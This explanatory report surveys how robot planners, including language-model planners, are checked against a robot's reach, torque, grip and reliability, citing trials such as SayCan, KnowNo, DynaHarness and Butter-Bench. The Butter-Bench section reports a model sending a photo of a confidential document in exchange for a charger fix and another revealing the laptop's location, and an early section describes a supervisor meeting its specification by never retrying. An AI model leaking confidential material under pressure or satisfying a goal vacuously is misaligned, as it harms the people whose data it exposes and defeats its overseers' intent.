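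The specification needs assumptions because no supervisor can finish a job if every grasp fails forever. A natural assumption is that a capability that has failed will eventually succeed. The specification then requires, roughly, that the robot reach its goal if every outstanding capability eventually succeeds.

But an "if" statement is also true when its first half is false. Suppose the workshop robot's first grasp fails. The supervisor records the grasp as outstanding until it succeeds. If the supervisor never tries again, the grasp can never succeed, so the assumption is false and the supervisor no longer has to reach the goal. It could send the robot back and forth between the table and the door forever, with every precondition holding at every step, and still meet its specification.

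Conner and colleagues found that realizable specifications of this kind can produce supervisors with such cycles. Removing the record of outstanding capabilities does not fix the problem, because the assumption then holds even if every attempt fails, as long as the supervisor does something else between attempts, such as logging the failure.

They recommend a weaker guarantee, that the robot reaches its goal unless failures continue forever. Without the record of outstanding capabilities, only this version produced working supervisors in all six test cases with every encoding of the capabilities. They also added an auditor, a program that searches the finished supervisor for deadlocks and states from which the robot can't reach its goal. If the auditor confirms such a defect, the software doesn't build the controller.

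They then flew a quadcopter under audited supervisors. In normal flights it completed its mission, and when the tracking system lost the drone's position, the supervisor followed the failure-handling steps that the auditor had checked. They present the flights as qualitative evidence and give no success rate. Drones are a good reason to want an audit, because a drone that kept repeating a pointless cycle in the air would eventually run out of battery, whereas a coffee machine could do the same without hurting anyone.

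### What a check on names and symbols misses

These checks compare names and symbols, so they miss several kinds of mismatch between a plan and what the robot can do that depend on weight, friction and distance.

- An undeclared quantity. If "grasp" requires only an empty hand and a nearby box, a 15 kg box passes.
- A wrong state. If the camera misreads a closed door as open, the checker will pass a step that goes through it.
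- A false report. If the grasp skill reports success with nothing between the fingers, the supervisor moves on. Conner and colleagues leave the reliability of these reports to the capability's own software.
- A change in performance. A worn gripper keeps the same name, preconditions and listed effects as a new one.

Raman and colleagues assumed these problems away, since they treated every skill as working perfectly once its preconditions held.

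Even so, many planning errors are symbolic. Byrd and colleagues' language models proposed steps with unmet preconditions about a quarter of the time, and catching those errors required no physics. It is much less clear how many of the blocked steps would have hurt anyone. A checker that helps a robot finish more tasks may also help it finish more harmful ones, as better feasibility did in DESPITE.

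Symbols can also have numeric limits. VeBot's language limits the gripper's opening to a set range, and an engineer could add a 10 kg limit to "grasp" in the same way. But the checker would then need the box's weight, which the label "box" doesn't include.

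## Experiments that check reach, force and the chance of success

Physical checks use the numbers that a label like "box" leaves out, such as the box's position, width and weight. A sensible order is to check reach first, then collisions, grip and load, because a planned path is useless if the arm cannot reach the end of it.

### Reach and collisions

Inverse kinematics is the calculation of joint angles that put the gripper at a given position and orientation. Take an arm that moves in a flat plane, with an upper arm of 0.5 m and a forearm of 0.4 m. To put its tip at a distance d from the shoulder, the elbow must bend by an angle θ, where

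cos θ = (d² − 0.5² − 0.4²) / (2 × 0.5 × 0.4)

At 0.7 m the right-hand side is 0.2, so the elbow bends by about 78°, in either direction. At 1 m it is 1.475, so the point is out of reach, because no angle has a cosine above 1. The calculation requires the length of each link, the range of each joint and the offset from the last joint to the tip of the tool. Real arms usually have six or seven joints. Their software often searches for a solution from a starting guess and can miss one that exists.

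A collision check then tests whether the arm can get there without hitting anything. It needs the shapes of every part of the arm and whatever the gripper is holding, plus a map of the obstacles. *REAP* (2026), a paper on rearranging objects with a simulated arm, runs the two checks in this order. For an open tabletop, its software tries up to three starting guesses for the joint angles. A path planner called RRT-Connect then grows branching sets of random arm positions from the start and the goal until they meet. If either stage finds nothing within its planning limit, the software treats the action as infeasible.

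"Infeasible" can therefore mean "not found in time", which causes false rejects. A longer time limit reduces these errors but makes the robot wait. *Learning Motion Feasibility from Point Clouds in Cluttered Environments* (2026) notes that proving no path exists is still difficult after nearly five decades of research.

For stacking blocks, REAP's software calculates every joint solution along a vertical approach and tests the motions against exact shapes with a clearance of 2 mm. That works in a simulator, where the position of every object is known exactly. On a real robot whose camera is off by a centimetre, a 2 mm clearance would do little to prevent collisions.

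### Grip and load

A grasp check needs the gripper's opening width and finger shape, and the object's width and surface. It can run before the grasp to test whether the object fits, and again afterwards to test whether the fingers are holding anything.

*DynaHarness* (2026), which describes a control system for robot arms, reports false rejects from a limit on how far the gripper could close. The limit rejected about a third of real grasps on a 15.4 mm drawer handle, presumably because the handle was so thin that the fingers were almost shut, as if they had missed it. Widening the limit and moving the grasp 20 mm along the handle raised success at opening the drawer from 11 to 18 of 20 attempts. The test combined both changes, so it does not show how much the wider limit helped.

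A load check needs the mass of each link, the torque limit of each joint, and the object's mass and position, because a single payload figure is not enough, as the earlier example of the 8 kg lift showed. But checking only against the torque limits can be too permissive. *Feasibility Distance Fields for Heterogeneous Constraints in Robot Configuration Space* (2026) gives the example of the UR5e, a common industrial arm rated for 5 kg. With the arm at rest, no joint reaches its torque limit in any posture until the load is about 12 kg. A check against those limits would therefore pass an 11 kg box in every posture, with little torque left for acceleration. The paper's method requires every joint to keep some torque in reserve. It also takes the payload as an input, because a map of safe postures for one payload is wrong for another.

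*Dynamics-Compliant Trajectory Diffusion for Super-Nominal Payload Manipulation* (2025) argues that a robot could use this slack to handle heavier payloads within its hardware limits if its software considered the arm's posture and motion instead of a single nominal payload figure. This would remove some false rejects, but it would also use up the margin that protects the robot when its model is slightly wrong.

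In *HLO-AMP* (2026), a humanoid robot exceeded the rated torque of some joints while picking up and carrying a 7 kg object. Its waist joint peaked at 116% of its rated torque, an ankle at 114% and an elbow at 107%. A check on the arms alone would have missed the two largest overloads, at the waist and ankle, which came from supporting the shifted weight. Joints can exceed their rated torque without breaking, so these figures are evidence of a mismatch between the task and the robot's capability, but not of harm.

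### Leaving the numbers to the robot's software

*Embodied Zero-Shot Task Planning* (Tankersley, Amiri Golilarz and Korivand, 2026) describes a system built around physical checks. The robot is a simulated Franka Research 3, an arm with a two-finger gripper. The planner, a language model called GPT-5 mini, receives a summary of the scene and returns the type of task, the objects involved, the relation between them, a preferred direction of approach and any objects to avoid. The system rejects any coordinate, joint angle or gripper width that the model writes.

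Deterministic modules do the rest. They choose the grasp, solve the inverse kinematics, check for collisions, and confirm contact and lift. If the planner names an object to avoid, the software measures the object's footprint with a depth camera, adds a margin and treats the enlarged shape as an obstacle. After a failed grasp or placement, the planner receives a text description of the failure and can suggest another approach, which must pass the same checks.

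A second model, Qwen3-VL 8B, helps identify objects, for example when two cubes differ only in size. The full system completed 37 of 40 simulated trials, and a version without this second model completed 4. The full system's three failures each involved a distractor of a different size or a partly hidden object.

Both versions had the same physical checks, so these numbers don't show whether the checks work. The difference between them measures the value of recognising objects and confirming results by sight. Testing the checks would require a version in which the language model writes its own coordinates, which the trials did not include. The modules also do not appear to check load or torque, which hardly matters for small blocks but would for a 15 kg box.

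### Training a planner on reach and collision errors

Researchers can also use physical checks to train a planner to make better plans. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Collision- and Reachability-Aware Multi-Robot Control with Grounded LLM Planners*, using BoxNet, a task in which several robot arms pass boxes across a grid until each box reaches its target. Each arm can reach only the squares around its base. The language model writes the coordinates of every movement, so it can easily send an arm beyond its reach or into another arm.

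Training started with two small models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters. The models first learned from worked examples, in which a search program supplied the plan and GPT-4o mini wrote the reasoning. Then, during reinforcement learning, each model wrote several plans for each task, and a simulator ran them. A plan earned 1 point only if it completed the task with no unreachable target and no collision. It also earned 0.1 for using the required format, and lost 0.1 for each step beyond the length of the search program's plan.

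The table shows the share of tasks completed in a flat version of BoxNet and in a 3D version with simulated UR5e arms. Each model planned in two ways, all at once and one step at a time, and the table gives the better result.

| Model | Flat | 3D |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 12% |
| o4-mini | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion, untrained | 0% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion, trained | 68% | 48% |
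| Qwen 3, 4 billion, untrained | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion, trained | 87% | 53% |

After training on the worked examples alone, the 4-billion-parameter model completed 45% of the flat tasks, so reinforcement learning added a great deal. However, the reward combined finishing the task with obeying the limits, and Ji and colleagues did not train a model without the reach and collision checks, so the contribution of those checks is unknown. Some of the gain must come from practice at BoxNet. The untrained models had no such practice and date from 2024 and 2025, so their results are weak evidence about how current models would do.

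The training carried over to new layouts. The 4-billion-parameter model completed 79% of flat tasks with the robots in random positions, and 87% with the boxes at coordinates it had not seen. In the 3D version, it failed almost half the time, so a planner trained on a checker's feedback still needs a checker when it runs. Ji and colleagues suggest that the model did worse in 3D because the flat version leaves out some physical limits, but it also had far fewer 3D tasks to learn from (1,800 compared with 55,000).

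### Estimating whether a skill will work now

A path planner can tell that an arm can reach a can of cola, but not how often the robot's grasping skill picks one up. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, estimated this from experience. Their system is SayCan, the planner introduced earlier, which scores every skill the robot has and runs the one with the highest score:

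score = chance that the skill is the right next step × chance that it succeeds from here

The language model supplies the first number. Suppose somebody asks for an apple while the robot is in an empty corridor. The language model might give 0.6 to "pick up the apple" and 0.3 to "find an apple". If the estimated chances of success are 0.05 and 0.9, the scores are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for an apple first. (These numbers are invented.)

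The second number comes from reinforcement learning. An attempt at a skill earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the average reward from a given situation is the chance of success there. A neural network learns to predict that average from the camera image.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions with a wheeled, one-armed robot. In a mock office kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, raters judged 84% of SayCan's plans correct, against 67% when the language model chose alone. The gap was largest on the 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and its surroundings. SayCan got 7 of these right and the language model alone got 2. This is good evidence that knowing what the robot can do at that moment improves plans, though 11 is a small sample. The success estimates also caused 35% of SayCan's remaining errors.

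In the real kitchen, SayCan's share of correct plans fell only to 81%, but its share of completed tasks fell from 74% to 60%. In a test with drawers, all 21 plans were correct, but the robot completed only a third of them. SayCan estimates the chance that each skill will succeed from the current state, but it never calculates the chance that the whole plan will work.

SayCan also has no minimum score, so it runs the highest-scoring option even when every option is likely to fail. The chance of success also doesn't measure how bad a failure would be, so a sponge and a full glass can get the same score if the robot drops them equally often.

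### Ten steps at 95%

If each step of a plan succeeds 95% of the time and the steps are independent, ten steps all succeed with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So a robot whose skills each look reliable fails at four in ten plans. For the whole plan to succeed 95% of the time, each step would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

Retries help a lot. If the robot can try each failed step once more, with the same chance of success, a step fails only 0.25% of the time and the ten-step plan succeeds about 97.5% of the time. But the robot has to notice the failure, and the step must still be possible, which it isn't if the robot has broken the glass it was handling.

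Real failures are often not independent. Suppose a badly calibrated camera ruins every grasp on 5% of days, and every grasp works on the other days. Each step still succeeds 95% of the time, but so does the whole plan, and retrying on a bad day doesn't help. The success rate per step is therefore not enough to predict how often a long plan will succeed.

Wang and colleagues tested whether VLMs did better when they could replan once after a failed step. The VLMs gave coordinates for each placement, and a motion planner rejected movements that would cause a collision. Replanning raised the share of runs with every object in place by an average of 21.7% over 12 combinations of model and task, and the gain was statistically significant in seven. It did not help the models follow rules about the order of moves. One likely reason is that breaking such a rule does not make a movement fail, so it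 never triggered a new plan.

### Calibrating when to ask for help

A robot can also improve its chances by asking a person for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when to ask. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a probability. These probabilities are often overconfident, so KnowNo measures how far to trust them.

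The method uses 400 example situations in which a person has marked the right answer. For each one, the software records 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means the model did badly. To be right 85% of the time, the software sorts the 400 scores from low to high and takes the 341st, which is 85% of 401, rounded up. (The actual method adds a small correction for chance variation in the sample.) If that score is 0.7, then in a new situation the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

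This technique is called conformal prediction. It guarantees that the right option is among those kept at least 85% of the time, no matter how inaccurate the model's probabilities are, as long as new situations come from the same distribution as the examples. A worse model makes the robot ask for help more often. With GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E regardless of their content, KnowNo still met its target but asked for help 86% of the time.

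For plans with several steps, KnowNo scores each example by the lowest probability the model gave to a right answer at any step. The guarantee then covers the whole plan, so it does not weaken with each step as it would if every step had its own 95% target.

In one test, a physical robot arm sorted toy food by a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. With help, it completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials, so someone had to be available nearly all the time.

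In a test of KnowNo with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time, above the target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses and that the person answers its questions correctly. The method calibrates only the planner's uncertainty about which action is right, so if somebody fitted a weaker gripper, the threshold would stay the same and the robot would ask for help no more often than before.

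### Skills that can refuse

DynaHarness checks each command while the robot works. A small VLM selects a skill and the objects it applies to. A deterministic program, which makes a decision twice a second, turns this selection into a command and monitors the command as it runs. The skills include hand-written routines for contact (such as grasping and turning knobs), routines for recovering from errors, and a VLA that the program can call when no other skill fits.

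Every command has to satisfy what the paper calls an execution contract:

- The program must work out all physical parameters and confirm the preconditions before anything moves. If it cannot, it refuses the command and records why.
- Each command has a budget of simulation steps and a lease, after which its permission to move the robot expires.
- A safety check runs 50 times a second and tests the budget, the lease and a speed limit.
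- A skill that cannot finish within the remaining budget refuses to start.

The last rule matters because some tasks allow only 300 steps. Picking up and placing an object takes about 230 steps and turning a knob takes about 211, so a robot that has just placed a pot has too few steps left to turn on the stove. Without the rule, it might start turning the knob and run out of steps before finishing.

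*DynaHarness* compares versions of the system on the same 800 simulated episodes.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 74.0% |
| Without recovery skills | 73.1% |
| Plans one step at a time but cannot change skills after a failure | 63.9% |
| Fixed plan from the start | 63.8% |
| Without the seven contact skills | 16.6% |
| Without contact or recovery skills | 15.8% |
| VLA alone | 16.2% |

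Most of the success comes from the contact skills. Every version except the VLA alone included the contract, and the version with the contract but neither group of skills did no better than the VLA. So there is no sign that the contract by itself helps a robot finish tasks, which is unsurprising because refusing a command does not complete one. The contract might still prevent dangerous movements, but the paper does not count harmful actions.

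Rejecting an action is useful when the system can try something else. The full system's success rate was about 10 percentage points higher than that of the version that could not change skills after a failure. In one episode, the planner proposed pushing a plate to the front of the stove. At step 10, the program rejected the push because the gripper's jaw was too narrow, and had the robot pick up the plate and carry it instead. During development, successes on that task rose from 0 to 8 out of 20 attempts.

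The simulator gave the program exact object positions and a signal when a task was complete, neither of which a physical robot has. On a real arm that located objects with cameras, the system completed 31 of 40 short tasks, such as stacking cups.

### Computed and learned checks

Inverse kinematics, collision checks and torque checks use a model of the robot, while SayCan's estimates and KnowNo's threshold come from examples. A computed check has to be run each time the robot makes a decision, whereas most of the work for a learned check is done beforehand. *Learning Motion Feasibility from Point Clouds in Cluttered Environments* trains networks to predict, from the raw points of a depth camera, whether a grasping motion is possible. Its training and test data together contain 2.71 million labels, which the planner RRT-Connect computed for 190 cluttered scenes. Such a network is usually faster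 than a path search, but it also learns the planner's mistakes, including any motion that the planner failed to find in time. In a fixed workspace, computed checks can also be done mostly in advance. REAP's software computed every motion for its shelves once and stored the space each one passes through, so the check became a lookup.

A computed check covers only the quantities in its model, but it can identify which limit the plan broke, so the planner can respond by moving the robot closer or choosing a lighter box. A learned estimate can reflect anything that affected the training attempts, such as a slippery can, but it is a single number and doesn't show the planner what to change.

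A computed check stays accurate in unfamiliar conditions as long as it has a correct description of the robot and a correct map. Hand-written rules can still be applied to cases they don't fit. One update to DynaHarness extended a rule for putting things inside a microwave to other fixtures, including a stove's flat hob, which the software treated as a cavity 5 mm tall. The robot succeeded 79 fewer times across five stove tasks before the developers reversed the change.

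Learned checks seem to cope better with new layouts than with new robot bodies. SayCan's plans were nearly as good in the real kitchen as in the copy, and the BoxNet planner lost only 8 points when the robots moved, but PhysVLM lost its lead on two arms it had not trained on. Three systems are too few to establish a pattern, but there is reason to expect one because examples from one arm contain little information about another arm's reach.

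It therefore seems sensible to use a learned estimate to rank the options and a computed check to rule some out. If a torque calculation shows an overload, the robot should reject that option even if past attempts suggest a high chance of success. A path search that runs out of time is a weaker reason to reject an option, because it has not shown that the movement is impossible. The robot could treat that result as inconclusive and search for longer or ask a person.

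## Trials and operations with physical robots

Most of the simulated tests gave the software exact object positions. On physical robots, arms sag, cameras drift out of calibration and a bad command can break something. Trials on physical robots are therefore the best place to look for harm from capability mismatch, but they are slow and expensive, so most are small.

### Butter-Bench

Sharrock and colleagues at the testing company Andon Labs published Butter-Bench in October 2025. The benchmark uses a TurtleBot 4, a research robot built on a robot-vacuum base, with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. A language model steers it by choosing one action at a time, such as driving a set distance, going to a point on the map, taking a photo or sending a message. The researchers chose a simple robot so that the scores would depend on the language model's decisions and not on a second model controlling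 an arm.

Six models attempted six tasks five times each. Three people also did the tasks. They used the same commands through a web page and did not know the tasks or the layout in advance.

| Task | Successful runs, all six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find parcels near the exit | 19 of 30 | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 13 of 30 | 100% |
| Notice that a person has left their desk, and ask or look for them | 0 of 30 | 100% |
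| Wait until the person confirms taking the butter | 3 of 30 | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 metres | 6 of 30 | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery and return to the charger within 15 minutes | 8 of 30 | 100% |

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 12 of its 30 runs (40%), while people averaged 95%. Claude Opus 4.1 completed 11, so the order of these two models means little. The gap between models and people is too wide to be due to chance, though newer models may have narrowed it.

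Little of that gap comes from the robot's physical limits. The two tasks about noticing and waiting for people account for 57 of the 131 failures, and this robot can easily wait or send a message. The closest thing to a capability mismatch is the 4-metre limit on each move. The models needed to split the route to the kitchen into legs, but they kept choosing points on a straight line to it, ignoring the walls. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the kitchen in three of its five runs, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck, because its failed attempts happened to make the robot drift round a corner until the kitchen was within range.

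They also tested for harmful behaviour that the robot could carry out easily. They let the battery run low, led the model to believe that the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in return for a picture of a confidential document on an open laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, possibly without understanding that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share pictures but told them where the laptop was. A better description of the robot's body would not have prevented either response.

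### What caused the falls on the stairs

The falls described earlier are best read as a case report. Sharrock and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may not have known about the wheels, or it may have misread the scene or controlled the robot poorly.

The paper does not say how many falls happened before the researchers told the model about the wheels and how many after. Its published system prompt mentions the tray and the missing arms but not the wheels, so it isn't clear which prompt the robot had at each fall.

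The photo and the model's written reasoning from just before each fall would help show why the robot fell. A model that wrote "ramp" had misread the scene, while one that wrote "stairs" and drove on had probably misjudged what the robot's body could do. But written reasoning does not always match what a model does, so an experiment would be better evidence. The robot could approach a low step with a foam mat below it. In different runs, the researchers would tell the model that the robot has wheels, that there is a step ahead, both, or neither.

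If the robot falls mainly because the model doesn't know it has wheels, mentioning the wheels should prevent most falls and mentioning the step should not. If it falls mainly because the model misreads the scene, the opposite should happen. If it still falls when the model has both facts, that would suggest poor control of movement. Ten runs per condition would be enough to detect a large effect, since five falls in one condition and none in another would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

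### Nine models on a two-armed robot

In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger experiment. Nine models, some of them at several settings, controlled a two-armed robot on six tabletop tasks, such as stacking bowls, putting objects in a safe and capping a pen. Each of the 15 combinations of model and setting had 20 trials per task, for a total of 1,800 trials. For each action, the model gave a position, an angle and a gripper opening for each arm, and software calculated the joint angles. Each trial was limited to 40 actions.

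The score gives partial credit for the furthest stage the robot reached, even if it later undid the work. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average, 48.4%, with Claude Opus 5.5 0.13 points behind. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested, graded every trial from video, which could bias the ranking. Between July and October 2026, the best score doubled about every 54 days. That pace can't last, because 48% leaves room for only one more doubling.

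A separate paper, *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), describes the open-source software used in the trials. Before an arm moves, small programs called guards can approve, change or reject the command. The trials used two guards. One keeps commands within the arms' operating limits. For example, if the model commands the gripper to open wider than it can, the guard substitutes the widest possible opening. The other limits how far an arm can move in one action, to prevent sudden movements that could damage equipment or injure someone.

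Clipping prevents the motors from trying to push a joint or gripper past its range. But it does not check for collisions or excessive force, and it can send the arm to a place the model did not choose. In the earlier example of an arm with a 0.4 m forearm, if a target requires the elbow to bend by 90° but the joint stops at 70°, clipping the angle leaves the tip about 14 cm from the target. Rejecting the command and reporting the limit would at least prompt the model to choose again.

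With clipping, a model that often outputs impossible positions may also score the same as one that never does. Leet and colleagues do not report how many commands the guards changed, so the trials can't show how much damage the guards prevented. The researchers could estimate this without risking an arm by recording the unclipped commands and replaying them in a simulator.

The guards also did not account for how long an arm could hold a position. Gemini 4 Argon reasoned slowly, and it sometimes left the arms in positions that were within the operating limits but probably made the motors work hard against gravity. Occasionally an arm overheated and the trial ended early.

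### Limits the models noticed and limits they missed

Every model recognised that it had to pinch the rim because the bowls were wider than the gripper could open. The bowls' walls were so thin that the gripper gave about the same reading whether or not it was holding one, which made it hard to tell if the pinch had worked. The five stronger models lifted the bowl slightly to check, and each completed the task in at least 70% of trials. The four weaker models often misinterpreted the reading and let go of bowls they already held, and none completed the task in more than 25% of trials.

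The models did much worse when reach was a limit. In one task, the robot had to stand up bottles so far away that its arms were almost fully stretched. The setup also limited the gripper's tilt to about 34° in either direction. The robot stood up one bottle in only 6 of 180 trials and never stood up two. Moving the bottles closer first might have helped, but the models often failed to find a strategy that suited the robot's limits. As in the PhysVLM experiment, plans failed when objects were at the edge of reach, though failing to stand up a bottle is harmless.

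Models could also end a trial with a "give up" action, for which they had to give a reason. The action was meant for refusing unsafe tasks and for errors that made the task impossible. Leet and colleagues do not report how often any model used it. They say that models rarely got stuck and that when a strong model scored poorly, it had usually made an error it couldn't undo, such as knocking an object off the table or squeezing the pen lid so that it shot out of reach. Giving up would have been appropriate after such errors. Counting how often models did so, and how often they gave up on tasks they could still do, would show whether they used the action appropriately.

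### Tracing the reports of damaged hardware

In the LEASH paper, Zhu and colleagues write that tests of GPT-6 Astra on real robots have revealed unsafe actions and hardware damage. They cite two papers whose lead authors share surnames with those of DESPITE and PhysVLM, but the research groups are different.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on RoboDojo, the benchmark that also supplied the six tasks in the two-armed trials. In simulation, Astra ranked above all 40 published robot-control models but succeeded in only 22.48% of trials on average. The researchers then tried it on physical arms but stopped because it repeatedly issued "physically unreasonable or unsafe actions". Some of these actions damaged equipment, but nobody was hurt.

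They do not report what broke in the physical tests, how often, or after which command, so it is unknown whether a capability error caused the damage. In the simulation, the prompt stated the arms' reach and the table's height, and the software rejected unreachable targets but did not guarantee a collision-free path. In one simulated run, Astra knocked over a tower of blocks while reaching for the next one. If the physical arms used the same software, a collision is a more likely cause of the damage than an unreachable target.

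The reported trials also don't give a usable damage rate, because Zhang and colleagues call the 33 recorded trials a selective sample that they kept from around the time they stopped testing. Leet and colleagues describe the tests as ending after 33 recorded trials, which could be misread as meaning that the number of incidents can be divided by 33. Only one of the 33 was a full success.

In the other, more specific paper that LEASH cites, *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave Astra five tasks on a wheeled robot with two arms. Astra succeeded in 10 of 25 trials without a demonstration. Their analysis of the failures describes a toppled shelf but no damage to the robot.

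| Event | Capability error? |
|---|---|
| Astra turned the wrist inward after grasping a block, reached a joint limit and could not place the block | Yes, the range of the joint |
| Astra tried to grasp a mango along its longer side, which was too long for the gripper | Yes, the gripper's opening |
| Astra lowered the gripper too early and the arm met a peach | Not of the arm alone, because an angled approach would have avoided the peach |
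| Astra knocked over a shelf while rearranging fruit and vegetables | Probably not; the paper describes unintended contact |
| Unspecified actions damaged equipment in the RoboDojo tests | Unknown |

The two clear capability errors only stopped the task. The first may have done no harm because the software enforced the joint limits. The toppled shelf was the most harmful event Zhou and colleagues describe. A perfect record of the arm's limits would probably not have prevented it, but a collision check with an accurate map of the shelf might have.

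One demonstration of a similar task raised successes from 10 to 20 out of 25, and from zero to three out of five on the mango task. The overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance, and the robot was the same in both conditions, so an example can evidently help a model work within a robot's limits. However, Zhou and colleagues counted completed tasks but not dangerous contacts, so the comparison does not show whether the demonstrations made Astra safer.

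A successful run can also hide a mismatch between the commanded and actual movements. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a physical run in which all 26 arm movements stalled short of their target or ran out of time. The joints were typically about 4° off and at worst about 11°. The robot still picked up the object, so the run counted as a success. These errors matter to anyone standing near the arm, because a safety margin calculated from the commanded position would have been wrong.

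Trials on physical robots also tend to leave out the most dangerous behaviour. Zhang and colleagues stopped when equipment broke, and Zhu and colleagues left the erratic GPT-6 Luna out of their physical tests. Both decisions were sensible, but they result in the fewest trials for the planners most likely to cause harm. Case reports have the opposite bias, because people are more likely to write up a robot that falls down the stairs than one that stops at the top.

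### The Perseverance drives

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove two routes on Mars that Anthropic's model Claude had planned. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages the rover for NASA, gives the distances as 210 and 246 metres in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover there directly. People normally plan a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and see the result only after the drive. A bad route can end a mission. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again.

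For these two drives, the process had five steps:

1. JPL's engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover.
2. Claude studied images from orbit and data on slopes, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and built a path from ten-metre segments. It then criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's own language.
3. The engineers ran the commands through a digital twin, which is a virtual replica of the rover.
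4. The engineers reviewed the route and made small changes.
5. The rover drove the route. Its own navigation system, AutoNav, helps it steer around obstacles between waypoints.

The twin checked over 500,000 telemetry variables, which are measurements that a spacecraft reports about itself. NASA JPL describes this as a check that the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. The twin therefore covers both software and movement, whereas most of the checkers in earlier experiments covered only one. However, the number of variables does not show how complete the check is. The torque check described earlier passed a dangerous lift because it left out only the weight of the arm.

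Anthropic describes only one change in detail, which engineers made after looking at images from the ground that Claude had not seen. The images gave a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, so the engineers divided that part of the route more finely. The change addressed a gap in Claude's information about the terrain and was unrelated to the rover's capabilities. Neither account mentions the twin rejecting a command.

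The drives are good evidence that engineers can fit an AI planner into a careful verification process, but they do not show how much the twin contributed. There was no comparison drive without the twin, and nobody would risk a rover on one. JPL could instead plant errors in old plans, such as a slope that is too steep or a command in the wrong order, and count how many the twin detects. The two successes are also weak evidence of Claude's reliability, since on their own they are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 78%.

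### Why few robots have a digital twin

JPL has unusually good conditions for using a twin. The rover is valuable enough to justify years of modelling, the rocks along its route do not move between planning and driving, and the engineers have time to check each drive before they send it. But a kitchen robot may have to act within seconds of somebody moving a chair. Its manufacturer may also sell thousands of copies with different wear and perhaps different tools, so one twin would not describe them all accurately.

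Handling objects is also harder to model than driving across a mapped surface. Whether a gripper can hold a soft bag depends on friction and on how the bag deforms. Leet and colleagues ran their trials on physical arms partly because simulators may not fully capture sagging arms, drifting calibration and the shift in an object's apparent position between cameras.

Building a twin may become much cheaper. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) mentions a Google demonstration in which Gemini 4 Argon built a simulated twin, practised the task in it, and then controlled a physical Spot. Boston Dynamics reports that customers have more than 1,500 Spots, so even a rough twin would have many uses if a model could adapt it to each site.

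But a twin is a weaker check when the planning model also built it. If the model treats a wet floor as dry, the plan and the twin will contain the same error, and the plan will pass. Before relying on such a twin, engineers would need to compare its predictions with measurements from the physical robot, including tests with the surfaces and loads where a mistake could hurt someone.

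## Bug records and accident reports

Bug trackers and accident files record unplanned failures in software and workplaces that people were using. In a trial, by contrast, researchers choose the tasks and usually stop before anyone gets hurt.

### How a robot's modules come to disagree

Most of the public bug records concern robots that run the Robot Operating System (ROS), a software framework that usually runs on top of Linux. A ROS robot consists of many separate programs called nodes. One might read the camera, another plan the arm's path and a third drive the motors. They exchange data mainly through named channels called topics. A node publishes messages to a topic and every node that subscribes to the topic receives them, without either side having to identify the other.

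This makes it easy to assemble a robot from modules written by strangers, but each module has its own assumptions. ROS checks that a message has the right type but not what its numbers mean. One node may send a turning speed in radians per second while the next reads it as degrees per second. The robot then turns about 57 times too slowly, or 57 times too fast if the error is reversed.

In *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS*, Canelas, Fonseca and Schmerl (2024) collected errors of this kind from a forum where ROS developers ask for help. They and a fourth researcher read 228 questions, stopping when new ones no longer added categories, and identified 50 types of misconfiguration. Several concern the robot's body. A developer may enter the wrong wheel radius, leave a joint out of the file that describes the robot, or keep default controller settings that don't suit the machine.

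They then reviewed 18 published techniques for preventing or detecting such errors. Together, these addressed 23 of the 50 error types, often only for particular robots. Only six used information about the robot's hardware or surroundings, so errors in describing the robot's body probably get less automatic checking than errors in the code.

The study shows what kinds of error occur but not how often they occur or how much harm they do. It used only questions with an accepted answer, and a developer has to notice a problem before asking about it.

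### 221 bugs in seven systems

In *ROBUST*, Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2024) studied 221 bugs from seven ROS systems, including a small wheeled robot, a service robot and the drivers for two makes of industrial arm. They rebuilt the faulty version of each program so other researchers can run it, and labelled each bug's cause and effects.

The category closest to capability mismatch is "models", which covers faults that give the robot an inaccurate picture of itself or its surroundings. It contains 20 of the 221 bugs, or 9%. General programming mistakes account for 123 bugs, and problems building or installing the software account for 77. A bug can have more than one label.

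Some of the bugs are clear capability mismatches. In the drivers for both makes of arm, incorrect joint limits made the arm collide with itself or try to reach impossible positions. In the software for a wheeled base, a hard-coded speed was too low to move a robot heavier than the developers had expected.

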